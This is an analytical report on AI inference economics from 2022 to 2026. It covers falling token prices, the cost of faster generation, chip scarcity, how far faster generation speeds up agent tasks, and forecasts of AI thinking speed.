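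Taalas planned to put a frontier model on its second-generation chip, the HC2, by the winter of 2026. At the HC1's density, a trillion weights would take 125 chips. The HC2 is supposed to be denser, but the model would still span many chips, so Taalas would face delays between chips that its first product avoids.

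## 2022 to 2026: the price of tokens and the price of speed

AI output of a given quality has become many times cheaper since 2023, but getting a single reply sooner still costs extra.

### How fast prices have fallen

Companies seldom cut a model's price much once it is on sale. The price of a given ability falls mainly when a new, cheaper model matches an older, more expensive one. Estimates of how fast prices fall therefore depend on how researchers judge whether two models are equally good.

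In 2025 Epoch AI tracked the price of the cheapest model that reached a fixed score on a benchmark, a standard test. Its *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that the price per token fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu 2026) reports that prices in that study fell 9-fold to 900-fold per year, depending on the score chosen.

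Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, priced the whole test instead of the token. They multiplied the number of tokens each model used on a test by the cheapest provider's price. They kept only models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and cost, and fitted

log(cost) = a + b × log(score / (1 − score)) + c × time,

where c is the rate at which the cost changes for a constant score. The cost fell 5.3-fold a year for graduate-level science questions (90% interval 2.4 to 11.5) and 11.7-fold for competition mathematics (5.3 to 25.9). For repairing software it fell 4.7-fold, but with only 13 data points the interval runs from 0.7 to 32, so the cost may even have risen.

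In 2026 Epoch AI measured the cost of completing tasks, using the cheapest combination of model, reasoning setting and token budget for each level of performance. It found that the cost of reaching a given level fell about 13-fold a year from 2023.

Zhu estimates a much slower decline. He combined 21,024 posted prices with a single capability scale built from 64 benchmarks, then fitted log price to capability and month. Between January 2025 and July 2026, the price per token at constant capability fell about 40% a year, or 1.7-fold. The average listed price rose about 7% a year over the same period, but the price at constant capability fell because the models on sale became much more capable.

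| Study | What it prices | Period | Annual fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2025 | Cheapest token at a fixed score | 2023 to 2025 | 9x to 900x |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Cheapest way to run a test at a fixed score | April 2024 to November 2025 | 5x to 12x |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | Cheapest way to complete a task | From 2023 | About 13x |
| Zhu | Average listed token at constant capability | January 2025 to July 2026 | 1.7x (1.4x to 2.4x across methods) |

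### Why the estimates disagree

Suppose a model costs $10 per million tokens, and a new one of equal ability arrives at $1 while the old one stays on sale at $10. The lowest price has fallen tenfold, but the geometric mean, which a fit like Zhu's follows, has fallen only 3.2-fold. An index that compares each model's price only with its own earlier price shows no fall.

But averaging explains only part of the gap. Zhu also tracked the cheapest listings, and found that the lowest price fell 1.6-fold a year among models above the median capability of January 2025, and 2.3-fold a year among those above the 75th percentile.

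The measured rate of decline also depends on the period covered. Prices fell very quickly in 2023, which Zhu's data don't include. All of the decline in his main index came in 2025, much of it in the months when models like DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 nano appeared. From January to July 2026 the index rose 5%, though the uncertainty interval includes both a fall and a larger rise.

The level of ability matters at least as much. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of reaching the highest range of science scores fell 31-fold a year, while the cost of reaching the lowest range, where models were already cheap, fell only 1.7-fold a year.

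The price per token can overstate how much cheaper a task has become, because newer models often write long chains of reasoning before they answer. If the price per token falls to a tenth but the model uses ten times as many tokens, the task costs the same. Zhu tried to measure the price per completed task, but he had only one count of each model's token use, from the summer of 2026, and had to apply it to all earlier months. His estimates are compatible with either a rise or a fall in the price per task. He withdrew a per-task result that had appeared in an earlier version of the paper.

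His per-token rate also depends on how much buyers pay for each step up in capability. Six of the ten benchmarks that link old models to new ones showed signs that some models had seen the questions in training. Leaving those six out barely changed the models' ranking, but in one version of the calculation it lowered the annual fall from 2.4-fold to 1.5-fold.

For a customer who will switch to whatever model is cheapest and good enough, 5-fold to 13-fold a year is the most useful range for 2023 to 2025. Zhu's rate better describes the price list as a whole. Neither is much help in predicting the next few years, especially since prices were flat in the first half of 2026.

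Customers who always want the best model have faced rising costs. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the record-setting model on a test grew 3-fold to 18-fold a year. If the price of computing falls tenfold but a new record takes a hundred times as much computing, the record costs ten times as much. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* argues that such costs may not stay high for long, because the price of any capability drops quickly once a model has reached it.

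### How much of the fall comes from better chips

Operations per dollar improved by about 49% a year between 2023 and 2025. Token prices fall for several reasons whose effects multiply together, so the share due to each is easiest to compare in logarithms. By that measure, better chips account for 25% of the fall when prices drop 5-fold in a year, 17% when they drop 10-fold and 16% when they drop 13-fold. They account for at most 18% of any fall in Epoch AI's 2025 study, and 6% of the largest.

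They would explain nearly 80% on Zhu's estimate. Software could still be improving, because Zhu's index measures list prices, which don't fall when a provider keeps its savings as profit.

Even 25% may be too high for services that write long replies, because writing depends heavily on memory bandwidth. Bandwidth per dollar has grown only about 8% a year over the long run, which would explain less than 5% of a 5-fold fall.

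Gundlach and colleagues separate the other causes by looking at open models, which any company can download and serve. Competition should keep their prices close to cost. If prices for all models fall faster than prices for open ones, the difference probably reflects shrinking profit margins. Dividing the fall for open models by the improvement in hardware leaves the part due to better models and software. Their published rates give this breakdown:

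| Cause | Science questions | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Total annual fall | 5.3x | 11.7x |
| Hardware | 1.4x (21% of the total in logarithms) | 1.4x (15%) |
| Better models and software | 3.2x (70%) | 3.3x (48%) |
| Competition | 1.2x (9%) | 2.5x (37%) |

The estimate for models and software doesn't depend much on the choice of hardware trend. Using 49% a year would change it from 3.2 to 3.1. The competition row is less certain. For science questions, the intervals for open models and for all models overlap almost completely, so competition may not have lowered prices at all. For mathematics they overlap only in part, which is better evidence that it did. Margins also can't keep shrinking. If half of a model's price is profit, as Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) guesses for OpenAI's models, giving up all of that profit would halve the price once.

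"Better models and software" includes training methods, better data, mixture-of-experts designs and distillation, in which a small model learns from the output of a large one. Some of these improvements also make replies faster, since a smaller model takes less time per token. Thinner profit margins only lower the price.

### What a faster reply costs

On a single H100, shrinking the batch below about 300 requests raises the cost of each token without producing it much sooner, because the chip has to read all the weights whatever the batch size.

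Dividing the model among more chips shortens the time needed to read its weights. In the simple version of Epoch AI's latency model, the fastest setting costs only about three times as much per token as the cheapest. At the fastest setting, the chips spend a third of their time reading weights and two thirds waiting for each other, so each token takes three times as much chip time.

Speed costs far more than that in real systems because the simple version leaves out the amount of data chips exchange, which grows with batch size. Fast replies therefore need small batches, so fewer customers share the cost of reading the weights.

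The full equations include this effect. The next table shows their solutions for Llama 3 70B with 16-bit weights, short texts and one token per pass, on servers with eight H100s. The costs are based on a price of $2 an hour per chip and include no profit.

| Servers sharing the model | Batch size | Tokens a second per user | Multiple of human speed | Cost per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
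| 1 | 512 | 32 | 2.5x | $0.27 |
| 1 | 256 | 54 | 4x | $0.32 |
| 1 | 128 | 67 | 5x | $0.52 |
| 1 | 64 | 77 | 6x | $0.91 |
| 2 | 64 | 87 | 7x | $1.59 |
| 2 | 32 | 96 | 7x | $2.88 |
| 2 | 16 | 102 | 8x | $5.47 |

Epoch AI's own program gives nearly the same result for the third row, 69 tokens a second at $0.52. Going from 32 to 67 tokens a second roughly doubles the cost, but going from 67 to 102, which is only about 50% faster, multiplies it more than tenfold. Steinhardt's rule, under which speed quadruples each time the cost doubles, greatly overstates the speed gained here.

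The table also shows that cheaper hardware raises speed only a little. If chip rents fell by 90%, the speed in the last row would cost $0.55, about what 67 tokens a second costs now, so replies would be 1.5 times as fast for the same money. In practice, the chips change as well as their rent, but the gain is still modest. Epoch AI estimates that each new generation from the V100 to the H100 raised speed by about 25% at a fixed cost per token.

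Speculative decoding, a software technique, doubles the calculated speed of Llama 3.1 405B while raising its cost only 12%, from $6.54 to $7.33 per million tokens.

Newer hardware has the same trade-off between speed and output. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* models a rack of 72 GB200 GPUs serving Kimi K2.6 with prompts of 8,000 tokens. Before any allowance for delays, the rack can generate 667,000 tokens a second for 869 users, or 767 each. With 100 users, each gets 1,088 tokens a second, 1.4 times as many, but the rack's total falls to 109,000, a sixth of what it was.

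Long contexts are expensive at any speed, because the GPU has to read each customer's KV cache separately. For Mistral Large 2 with a context of 100,000 tokens, one H100 takes about three hours to read the cache for a million output tokens. At $2 an hour, that costs $6.06, not including the cost of reading the weights.

### What providers choose to sell

In 2024 the fastest provider using Nvidia chips charged $0.20 per million tokens for Llama 3 8B at 400 tokens a second, and $0.90 per million for Llama 3 70B at 150 tokens a second. Epoch AI calculated that such prices were less than twice the cost of renting the GPUs.

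To explain why providers picked these speeds, Epoch AI assumed that a token's value to customers rises with some power of its speed. A power of about 3 fitted the market. With a power of 3, a token that arrives twice as fast is worth eight times as much, and a provider keeps adding speed until another 1% would raise the cost by 3%. This evidence is indirect because it infers what customers want from what providers chose. Providers may also have chosen high speeds to attract attention, which would make the estimate too high.

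The standard services for the largest models are slower. In spot checks in spring 2026, Epoch AI found about 30 to 35 tokens a second for GPT-5.5, 40 to 45 for Claude Opus 4.7 and 50 to 60 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. That is roughly 2 to 5 times human speed. On the Llama curve, tokens are cheap at these speeds, and a little more speed adds little to the price.

Fast tiers like Anthropic's and OpenAI's Ultrafast mode are for customers who want more speed. On the Llama curve, tripling the speed from 32 to 96 tokens a second costs about 11 times as much, and the 14-fold speedup that OpenAI advertises is impossible at any price. OpenAI needed Cerebras' wafers to achieve it, and their costs follow a different curve. Newer GPUs and better software would also reduce the cost of a fast tier below the H100 figures.

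### The cost of serving software as if it were a person

Operators also give up output to make a service feel responsive, usually by limiting the wait before a reply begins and the pauses between tokens. An AI agent that calls a model from a program can act only when it has the whole reply, so it doesn't use the text as it appears.

*Human-less LLM Serving* (Lian, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured how much these limits reduce output. The tests ran Qwen-2.5-32B on eight Nvidia H20s with 1,000 simulated agent sessions, each sending ten requests in sequence. Serving software splits a long prompt into chunks and generates some tokens for other users between them, so that the prompt doesn't hold everyone else up. Smaller chunks keep waits short, but the GPUs must reread the model's weights for each chunk.

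With the smallest chunks, 512 tokens, the system produced 15% less than with no limits when contexts were 8,000 tokens long, 40% less at 32,000 tokens and 60% less at 64,000. Only the 64,000-token result reaches the 60% to 93% range that earlier work had reported, although the paper places its findings in that range.

With chunks of 8,192 tokens, which are closer to what commercial services use, removing the limits raised output at the longest context from 4,260 to 5,130 tokens a second. The limits therefore reduced output by 17%, measured in the same way as the other losses. Lian and colleagues report a sacrifice of 20.4%, but that is the gain from removing the limits. For a simulated service with human users, who pause between requests, the loss was only about 2%, because the system had capacity to spare.

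The agents in this test would probably finish sooner without the limits. At the peak, 128 sessions shared 5,130 tokens a second, an average of about 40 each, compared with 33 under the commercial setting and 32 under the strictest one. The test was deliberately demanding, since every agent sent its next request immediately. Agents that have to wait for a program to run or a web page to load would strain the system less and gain less from removing the limits.

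So a provider could sell agents cheaper tokens by dropping guarantees that agents don't use. But 40 tokens a second is only about 3 times human speed. A customer who wants a single agent to finish as fast as possible has to pay for small batches.

### Scarce chips

Falling costs reach customers only if providers have enough chips to compete for them. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated how many tokens the world's GB200 and GB300 chips could generate if they all served Kimi K2.6 at a speed of at least 35 tokens a second per user. The estimate was 20 billion tokens a second with prompts of 8,000 tokens, 6 billion with prompts of 25,000, and 500 million with prompts of 128,000. Epoch AI adjusted these figures to match measurements on real systems, which reached 65% of their rated arithmetic speed and 30% of their rated memory bandwidth.

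This was plenty for short prompts. Google's services together were generating perhaps 130 million tokens a second. Programming agents could need between 200 million and 4 billion tokens a second, often with very long contexts, if every software engineer who used AI daily used it as heavily as staff at Meta or Apple reportedly could.

Epoch AI expected supply to grow 3.4-fold a year, while the number of tokens processed, both by Google and by all providers, was growing about 10-fold a year. If both trends continued, the price of tokens from large models would have to rise, or many users would have to move to smaller models. Anthropic had already reduced its usage limits at peak hours and encouraged customers to work at other times.

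The demand figures are weak evidence of a shortage because they count a token from a tiny model the same as one from a huge model. Much of the growth may come from small models that need little hardware. Supply has also grown faster than expected for some kinds of work. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that the capacity to run agents rose 4.6-fold in one year, while computing capacity rose only 2.6-fold. Even so, Epoch AI said in November 2026 that demand for AI chips still exceeded supply.

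Zhu's price index stopped falling in early 2026, possibly because of a shortage or because companies happened to release fewer cheap models for a few months.

A chip shortage makes fast replies harder to justify. On the Llama curve, a token delivered at 102 tokens a second takes about 20 times as much chip time as one delivered at 32. An operator with spare chips pays only for the extra time, but one whose chips are all serving paying customers must give up the sale of about 20 slow tokens for each fast token it sells.

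## 2024 to 2026: whether faster generation finishes work sooner

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools such as a command line or a web browser, and it spends only part of its time generating tokens. Suppose a task takes an hour, 40 minutes of which is spent generating tokens. If generation becomes ten times as fast, the 40 minutes shrink to 4, but the other 20 stay the same, so the task takes 24 minutes and finishes 2.5 times as fast. Even instant generation would leave 20 minutes, so faster generation alone could make this task at most 3 times as fast.

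This is Amdahl's law, named after the IBM computer designer Gene Amdahl, who made the argument in 1967 about machines with many processors. If a fraction p of the work becomes s times as fast and the rest doesn't change, then

overall speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s),

which can never exceed 1/(1 − p). The limit is 2 when p is 50%, 10 when p is 90%, and 100 when p is 99%. How much a faster chip helps an agent therefore depends mostly on p.

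### Where an agent's time goes

An agent works in turns. In each turn, the model reasons, writes a command, waits for a tool to run it and reads the result. *Exstill* (2026) estimates that a small model on a GPU serving one conversation takes about 2 milliseconds per token. At that speed, a turn of 1,000 tokens takes two to three seconds and a case of fifteen turns takes about half a minute, not counting the time tools take to run.

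In laboratory tests, the model usually takes most of the time. For *Agentic AI Workload Characterization* (2026), Yuan, Nayak and colleagues ran Anthropic's programming agent Claude Code with two open models, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.6-27B, on a pair of H100s. Across five sets of tasks, the models took 71% to 98% of the time and tools took the rest. Decoding made up 91% to 98.6% of the models' time. Reading context took little time because the GPUs kept the KV cache between turns. When too many agents shared the GPUs, their caches no longer fit, and on one set of tasks each agent's speed fell from 30 tokens a second to 10.

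*OSWorld-Human* (2025) studied agents that operate ordinary computer programs and found that one spent 76% to 96% of its time on planning and reflection, both of which call a model. In *SPORK* (2026), agents spent 16% to 37% of their time waiting for tools on three sets of tasks. *Rethinking AI Cloud Infrastructure for Agentic Serving Systems* (2026) reports 13% to 48% for tools, plus up to 9% for the software that runs the agent's loop. The model's share was lower in *AgentCgroup* (2026), at 40% to 45%, because preparing the isolated environment for each programming task took 31% to 48% of the time.

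The best data on everyday use come from *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026), which recorded about 4,300 sessions of 43 developers using Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. While an agent was working on a request, tools took 59.8% of the time and the model 41.0%. Tool calls longer than a minute were 4% of all calls but took 85% of the tool time. The median request took 38 seconds and the median generation time was 29 seconds, so faster generation would help a typical request more than the totals suggest.

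The 59.8% also includes time when the agent had handed work to subagents (other copies of a model), so part of it was generation. The developers recorded their own work on computer systems research, which may involve longer-running programs than most people's work.

The next table applies Amdahl's law to these shares, assuming that all of the model's time shrinks, including the time for reading context. Faster decoding alone would give a somewhat smaller speedup.

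| Study | Work | Model's share of time | Speedup if the model is 10x faster | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues | Data analysis (DABStep) | 96% to 98% | 7.4x to 8.5x | 25x to 50x |
| *OSWorld-Human* | Operating a computer | 76% to 96% | 3.2x to 7.4x | 4.2x to 25x |
| Yuan and colleagues | General assistant, most tool-heavy case | 71% | 2.8x | 3.5x |
| *AgentCgroup* | Programming, including set-up | 40% to 45% | 1.6x to 1.7x | 1.7x to 1.8x |
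| Zhu and colleagues | Programming, per request | 41% | 1.6x | 1.7x |
| Zhu and colleagues | Whole session, waits capped at an hour | 14.5% | 1.15x | 1.17x |

Over whole sessions, the agents spent 92.3% of the time waiting for people, although sessions left open for days inflate that figure. Capping each wait at one hour lowers the share to 64.3%. Eliminating those capped waits would make a session almost three times as fast at existing token speeds, a far larger speedup than instant generation could provide. The waiting isn't necessarily wasted, since a developer may be reading the agent's work or supervising another agent.

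Other kinds of agents vary just as much. In *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads*, Chang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured ten applications. In five of them, tools and their environments took about as much time as the model, or more. They also found that some sessions in commercial use sat idle for minutes to hours between steps.

### Delays that matter more when tokens are fast

Choi, Park and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of model speed directly in *Not All AI Agents Are Equal*. They recorded the answers of Google's Gemini 3 Flash, then replayed them with one, two or three times the original delay while the tools ran as usual. The model was three times as fast with the original delay as with the longest one. With that speedup, software repairs finished 2.6 times as fast when the tools had eight processor cores, but only 1.5 times as fast when they had two. Web research finished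 about 1.7 times as fast.

With two cores, faster answers made the rest of the work take longer, whereas Amdahl's law assumes that its duration stays the same. More agents ran their tools at the same time and competed for the processor. The tools hit their processor limit in 78% of the measured periods with fast answers, compared with 41% with slow ones.

Small delays also matter more as token generation gets faster. The median step in Zhu and colleagues' records has 214 tokens, which take 3.3 seconds to generate at 65 tokens a second and 0.2 seconds at 1,000. If each step also has one second of overhead, a 15-fold increase in token speed makes the step only 3.5 times as fast.

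OpenAI ran into this problem when it launched GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark. Yu and Nathan (2026) explain in *Speeding up agentic workflows with WebSockets in the Responses API* that users had to wait for the processors handling their requests before they could use the chips running the model. The service was reprocessing the conversation's history at every step. OpenAI changed it to keep a connection open and hold earlier results in memory, which made agents up to 40% faster. OpenAI's *WebSocket Mode* reports gains of that size for runs with 20 or more tool calls.

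The software company Cognition had a similar experience with its model SWE-1.5, which runs at up to 950 tokens a second on Cerebras hardware. Teo, Jha and colleagues report in *Introducing SWE-1.5* that rewriting parts of the agent saved up to 2 seconds per step. One engineer's routine edit went from about 20 seconds to under 5. The edit became at least four times as fast, while Cognition says the model is 13 times as fast as Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5. This is one example, and the company doesn't say which agent took 20 seconds.

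Part of the model's own time also passes before it starts writing. Zhu and colleagues estimate that Codex's first token takes 3.1 seconds to arrive, and that the rest follow at a median of 61 tokens a second. The median Codex step has 184 tokens, which take 3.0 seconds to write. If the initial wait stayed the same, writing ten times as fast would cut a typical step from about 6.1 seconds to 3.4.

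Engineers can remove much of this overhead, but running the tools is harder to speed up. *CPU Micro-Architectural Characteristic Sensitivity Study on CPU-Side Agentic Task Latency* (2026) found that the clock speed of the processor cores had the largest effect on how long an agent's tools take to run, while memory delay had little effect. The tools run on ordinary processors, whose single-thread performance had almost stopped improving by 2018.

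Another approach is to run a program's first lines while the model is still writing the rest, as in *Executing as You Generate* (2026). In the one-hour example, fully overlapping 40 minutes of decoding with 20 minutes of tool use would save 20 minutes. Once decoding takes only 4 minutes, overlap can save at most 4 minutes.

### Nvidia's claim of minutes instead of hours

In August 2026 Nvidia said that its Groq 3 LPX system enables coding "in minutes versus hours" and responds four times as fast as the nearest alternative. The announcement doesn't describe any timed coding task. A fourfold increase in speed would cut a two-hour task to 30 minutes only if generation took all of the time.

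The gain could be larger for a customer moving from an ordinary service. LPX's measured speed with Gemma 4 31B is almost 70 times that of a service that writes 50 tokens a second. At that speed, a two-hour task would take ten minutes only if everything except generation took no more than about 8 minutes, or 7% of the original time.

Yuan and colleagues used the same model in some of their tests. On their software engineering tasks, tools took up to 17.7% of the time, and reading context took up to 9% of the model's share. If both were at their maximum, generation would take 75% of the total, and a two-hour task would still take at least about half an hour however fast generation became. On their DABStep data-analysis tasks, where the model did nearly all the work, two hours could become 4 to 15 minutes. If generation took 41% of the time, as it did on average in the records of developers'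 everyday use, two hours would become 72 minutes. Nvidia's claim is therefore plausible for tasks that consist almost entirely of generation, but it doesn't fit the average in the developers' records.

Faster agents may not finish sooner if they use the speed to do more work. Nvidia suggests that they could inspect more files and run more checks while remaining responsive.

### Longer chains of reasoning

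The time a model spends writing is the number of tokens it writes divided by its speed. If a new model writes five times as fast but needs seven times as many tokens, it takes 40% longer. Reasoning models, which write out intermediate thoughts before they act, could easily have this effect.

In the eight customer-service cases that *Exstill* examined, 86% of the agent's tokens were reasoning. Assuming the other 14% would have been the same without reasoning, it made the output seven times as long. Yuan and colleagues found smaller shares: 46% to 68% for Gemma and 29% to 41% for Qwen. The share was also smaller in the developers' Codex sessions, where reasoning made up 41% of 90 million output tokens. By the same calculation, reasoning made these outputs 1.4 to 3.1 times as long.

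But reasoning can also reduce the number of turns. On one set of data-analysis tasks, Gemma needed an average of 18 turns with reasoning and 109 without. Without reasoning, it kept repeating edits that didn't work, and 95% of its 2,757 attempts failed. A model that thinks longer before each step can finish sooner if it avoids a loop like this.

For whole tasks, the developers' records work out to about 4,800 output tokens per request, which took an average of 1.7 minutes to generate. Harder tasks use far more tokens, but most of them aren't new text. In *Benchmarking Coding Agents for System-Level Performance Optimization* (2026), 1,755 attempts to make software run faster used 8.13 billion tokens and 369 hours, or about 4.6 million tokens and 13 minutes per attempt. On average, 94% of the tokens were earlier context read back from the cache. Across nine combinations of agent and model, token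 cost had almost no correlation with the score, and the most expensive combination scored worst.

These figures show that longer reasoning can cancel a severalfold gain in speed. Because they compare models and settings at a single point in time, they can't tell us whether this has happened over time. Measuring the trend would require running the same tasks on successive generations of models and recording how long each task took and how good the result was.

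### One fast researcher or many slow ones

People who think serial speed will matter most for research point out that discoveries build on each other, so extra copies of an AI can explore more alternatives at each stage but can't skip a stage. An AI that thinks ten times as fast gets through a year of sequential thinking in about five weeks.

The main objection, as with Yudkowsky's doublings, is that faster thinking doesn't speed up all of the work. Suppose a project needs ten rounds, each with a month of thinking and a month of experiments, so it takes 20 months. Thinking 100 times as fast reduces that to 10.1 months, and thinking even faster could save at most another 0.1 months.

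Fast thinkers could respond by planning each experiment more carefully. At 100 times the speed, ten months' worth of thinking takes three days. If that much planning halved the number of rounds, the project would take 5.5 months. Many copies could also reduce the number of rounds by designing several experiments to run at once, if they had the equipment.

A fast AI might also write better simulations and replace most physical tests with them. Sceptics answer that simulations need reliable data from real experiments, and that an AI's faster thinking doesn't make the computers running the simulations faster. Much of the disagreement is about how many real observations a trustworthy simulation needs. The number probably differs greatly between fields, and nobody knows it for the technologies that matter most in these arguments.

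Many experiments in AI research are computer runs, so the computing budget often limits how fast the research goes. A training run that needs a company's chips for a week doesn't get shorter if a researcher thinks of it faster. Making AI think faster also uses chips that could have run experiments. In Dean's example, making each copy of the model 30 times as fast reduced total output about 15-fold.

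Measurements of agents offer some evidence for both sides. In most of the laboratory tests, the model's sequential writing took most of the time, which supports the case for serial speed. In everyday programming, long-running programs took more of the time. Zhu and colleagues found that 75% of the Codex tool time they could measure in detail went to a command that agents often use to wait for earlier programs to finish. In *AgentCgroup*, running tests took 45% to 73% of the time agents spent on shell commands.

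The retrieval experiment by Choi and colleagues is a small example of available computing power limiting how fast work gets done. Their agents answered questions by searching a large collection of documents on a local machine. With two processor cores, making the model three times as fast shortened the work by about 1%. With the model at its fastest setting, going from two cores to eight made the work 13 times as fast.

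All of these tasks take minutes or hours, and their experiments are programs that an agent can start by itself, so they are weak evidence about research that depends on month-long laboratory tests.

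## 2023 to 2026: forecasts of large speedups, set against measured speeds

Forecasts of AI thinking speed range from 5 to more than 100 times human speed. The forecasters assume different human rates and different kinds of service, so their multiples can be compared only after converting them to tokens per second.

In *What will GPT-2030 look like?* (June 2023), Steinhardt expected a typical large model of 2030 to think 5 times as fast as a person, or 125 times as fast if its operator accepted a fifth of the throughput. In April 2025, Dean forecast 50 times human speed by the end of 2027. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, gave a range of 10 to 100 times human speed in *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024) and repeated it in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026).

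| Forecast | For | Forecaster's multiple | Tokens a second | Multiple at 13 tokens a second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steinhardt, median | 2030 | 5x | 42 | 3x |
| Steinhardt, 25th to 75th percentile | 2030 | 0.5x to 20x | 4 to 167 | 0.3x to 13x |
| Steinhardt, at a fifth of the throughput | 2030 | 125x | 1,040 | 80x |
| Dean, table | Early 2027 | None given | 230 | 18x |
| Dean, table | End of 2027 | None given | 430 | 33x |
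| Dean, summary | End of 2027 | 50x | 650 | 50x |
| Amodei, if he means thought | No date for speed | 10x to 100x | 130 to 1,300 | 10x to 100x |
| Amodei, if he means typing | No date for speed | 10x to 100x | 27 to 270 | 2x to 21x |
| Epoch AI's GPU trend, extended | 2030 | None given | About 100 | 8x |

Amodei has two rows because he says in a footnote that 10 to 100 times is "roughly the current speed of AI systems". He explains that they read a page in a couple of seconds and write one in about 20. If a page has 400 words, they write 27 tokens a second, which is ten times as fast as an advanced typist but only twice the rate of thought used in this report. Reading 400 words in two seconds is about 50 times the normal adult rate. His range therefore describes the chatbots of 2024 reasonably well, and doesn't by itself predict that they will get faster.

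Amodei's later essay is less consistent. He writes that AI systems can operate "hundreds of times faster than humans", but in the same passage he says they can take only ten cognitive actions for each human one. Fortune (2026) summarised the essay as predicting millions of AI instances at superhuman speed by about 2027. In the essay, that date applies to the size of the computing clusters, and so to the number of instances, not to their speed.

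Steinhardt's estimate of human thinking speed, 380 words a minute, is also uncertain. It comes from Korba's study of inner speech, which counted the words that went through people's minds. Steinhardt notes that when people expanded those words into full sentences, the count rose to about 4,200 words a minute, or 93 tokens a second. If people think at that rate, his typical model of 2030 would think at less than half human speed.

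### Where the numbers come from

Steinhardt's median depends more on customer demand than on hardware limits. He thought extra speed would stop being very useful at around 5 times human speed. Bigger models would make AI slower, while better chips and software would make it faster, and after more than ten hours with the data he was still very unsure which effect would be larger.

To test how size affects speed, Steinhardt's colleague Lev McKinney timed models as they counted upwards from 1. On one A100, the open Pythia model with 70 million parameters produced 530 tokens a second, and the one with 12 billion produced 30. A model k times larger was about k^0.6 times slower, close to the square-root rule that Epoch AI later proposed. Steinhardt's assumptions about training imply a model in 2030 about 45 times the size of GPT-3, which by this relation would run ten times slower than GPT-3 on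 the same hardware.

The 125x figure comes from Steinhardt's k-squared rule with k = 5. The rule replaces every k³ (125) copies of a model with one copy that runs k² (25) times faster, so total output falls to a fifth. Steinhardt starts with 1.8 million copies at 5 times human speed, each of which does a year's work in 2.4 months. He misapplies the rule when he says the operator could instead have 360,000 agents each finish a year's work in three days, because only 14,400 copies would remain at the higher speed. They would do 14,400 years of work in three days and would need 2.4 months to do 360,000.

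The rule also leaves out fixed delays, which make a large difference for GPT-3. Steinhardt estimated that spreading the model over 576 A100s would make it at least 30 times as fast as on one machine with eight. Eight A100s need about 21 milliseconds to read GPT-3's weights at 16 bits, so 30 times their best speed is about 1,400 tokens a second. Epoch AI's latency formula gives a maximum of 148 tokens a second for GPT-3, even on the newer H100. Engineers can shorten these delays, but nobody had shown in 2023 that they could remove nearly all of them.

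Another of his reasons for caution has since weakened. He calculated how fast each Nvidia chip could run a model while keeping its arithmetic units busy, which is proportional to

(memory bandwidth)³ / (operations per second)².

By this measure, the H100 is about 3 times worse than the A100 when both are compared at their 16-bit rates. Steinhardt's figure was 12 times worse because he used 2,000 trillion operations a second for the H100, about twice its 16-bit rate. Rubin is about 5 times better than the A100 because it has much more bandwidth for its arithmetic. An operator can therefore use small batches on Rubin without wasting as much of the chip as Steinhardt feared.

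### The chip behind the 50x forecast

Dean based his forecast on a hypothetical chip. He expected AI companies to automate much of chip design in 2027 and to build an inference chip with as much silicon as 60 H100s. The chip would have 360 stacks of memory directly on top of the logic and could read 720 TB a second from them in total. The leading company would use 6% of its computing capacity to run AI researchers, and by the end of 2027 that share would amount to about 10,000 of these chips.

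The speed in his table for early 2027, 230 tokens a second, follows from his assumptions. A model with 10 trillion parameters takes up 5 TB at 4 bits each, and a context of 20,000 tokens adds 25 GB of cache per request. With 300,000 copies running on 4,000 chips, every four chips would serve 300 requests. To produce one token for each request, they would read 5 TB of weights and 7.5 TB of cache. Four chips together read 2,880 TB a second, enough to do this about 230 times a second. He expected better algorithms to make a more capable model possible with 2 trillion parameters by the end of the year, which accounts for much of the rise to 430 tokens a second.

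This calculation allows no time for the chips to exchange results. Dean acknowledges this but says communication is unlikely to change his estimates much. That depends on the kind of link. His model has 250 layers, so four exchanges per layer would make 1,000 per token. At the 350 nanoseconds of Groq's links, these would add 0.35 milliseconds per token, cutting the speed for early 2027 from 230 to 213 tokens a second and his fastest setting from 1,350 to about 920. If each exchange instead took the 6.8 microseconds that Nvidia's standard software needed to start one in 2024, the two speeds would be 90 and 133. Even the better case is optimistic, because it assumes that each exchange takes a single hop in a system with as much silicon as 240 H100s.

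The number of copies is less reliable than the speed. Dean's table lists 17.8 TB of memory for the chip, but his footnote describes 360 stacks of 24 GB, which total 8.6 TB. With the smaller memory, a chip running the 10-trillion-parameter model would have room for 73 requests instead of the 440 in his high-volume example.

The forecast depends less on the imaginary chip than it seems to. The chip's bandwidth is 12 TB a second for each H100-sized piece of silicon, and each Rubin die already reads 9.6 TB a second. A rack of 72 Rubin GPUs has almost twice the bandwidth of one of Dean's chips, and more memory. To match the bandwidth of 10,000 of Dean's chips, a company would need about 375,000 Rubin GPUs. Measured by 16-bit arithmetic, these GPUs would be about a tenth of the capacity Dean expects the leading company to have, instead of 6%. That is expensive, but still the same order of magnitude.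 It would be harder to make the 144 dies in a rack work together on each token without much waiting.

The team also never unanimously considered the end of 2027 more likely than not. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland, one of the scenario's authors, explained that its timeline matched the lead author's median when they began writing. That median had moved later by publication, though nearly everyone on the team still thought the scenario's year was one of the most likely. Dean assumes the scenario's rapid AI progress in his section on speed, so a delay in that progress would delay the speeds too.

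### A slower forecast from GPU history

Epoch AI's 2025 paper gives the best basis for a sceptical forecast. Across three generations of Nvidia chips, serial speed at a fixed cost per token rose by about 25% per generation, though Epoch AI left open whether this would continue. If it did, and a new generation arrived every two years, a service that wrote 50 tokens a second in 2024 would write about 100 in 2030 and would take 24 years to go from 50 to 750.

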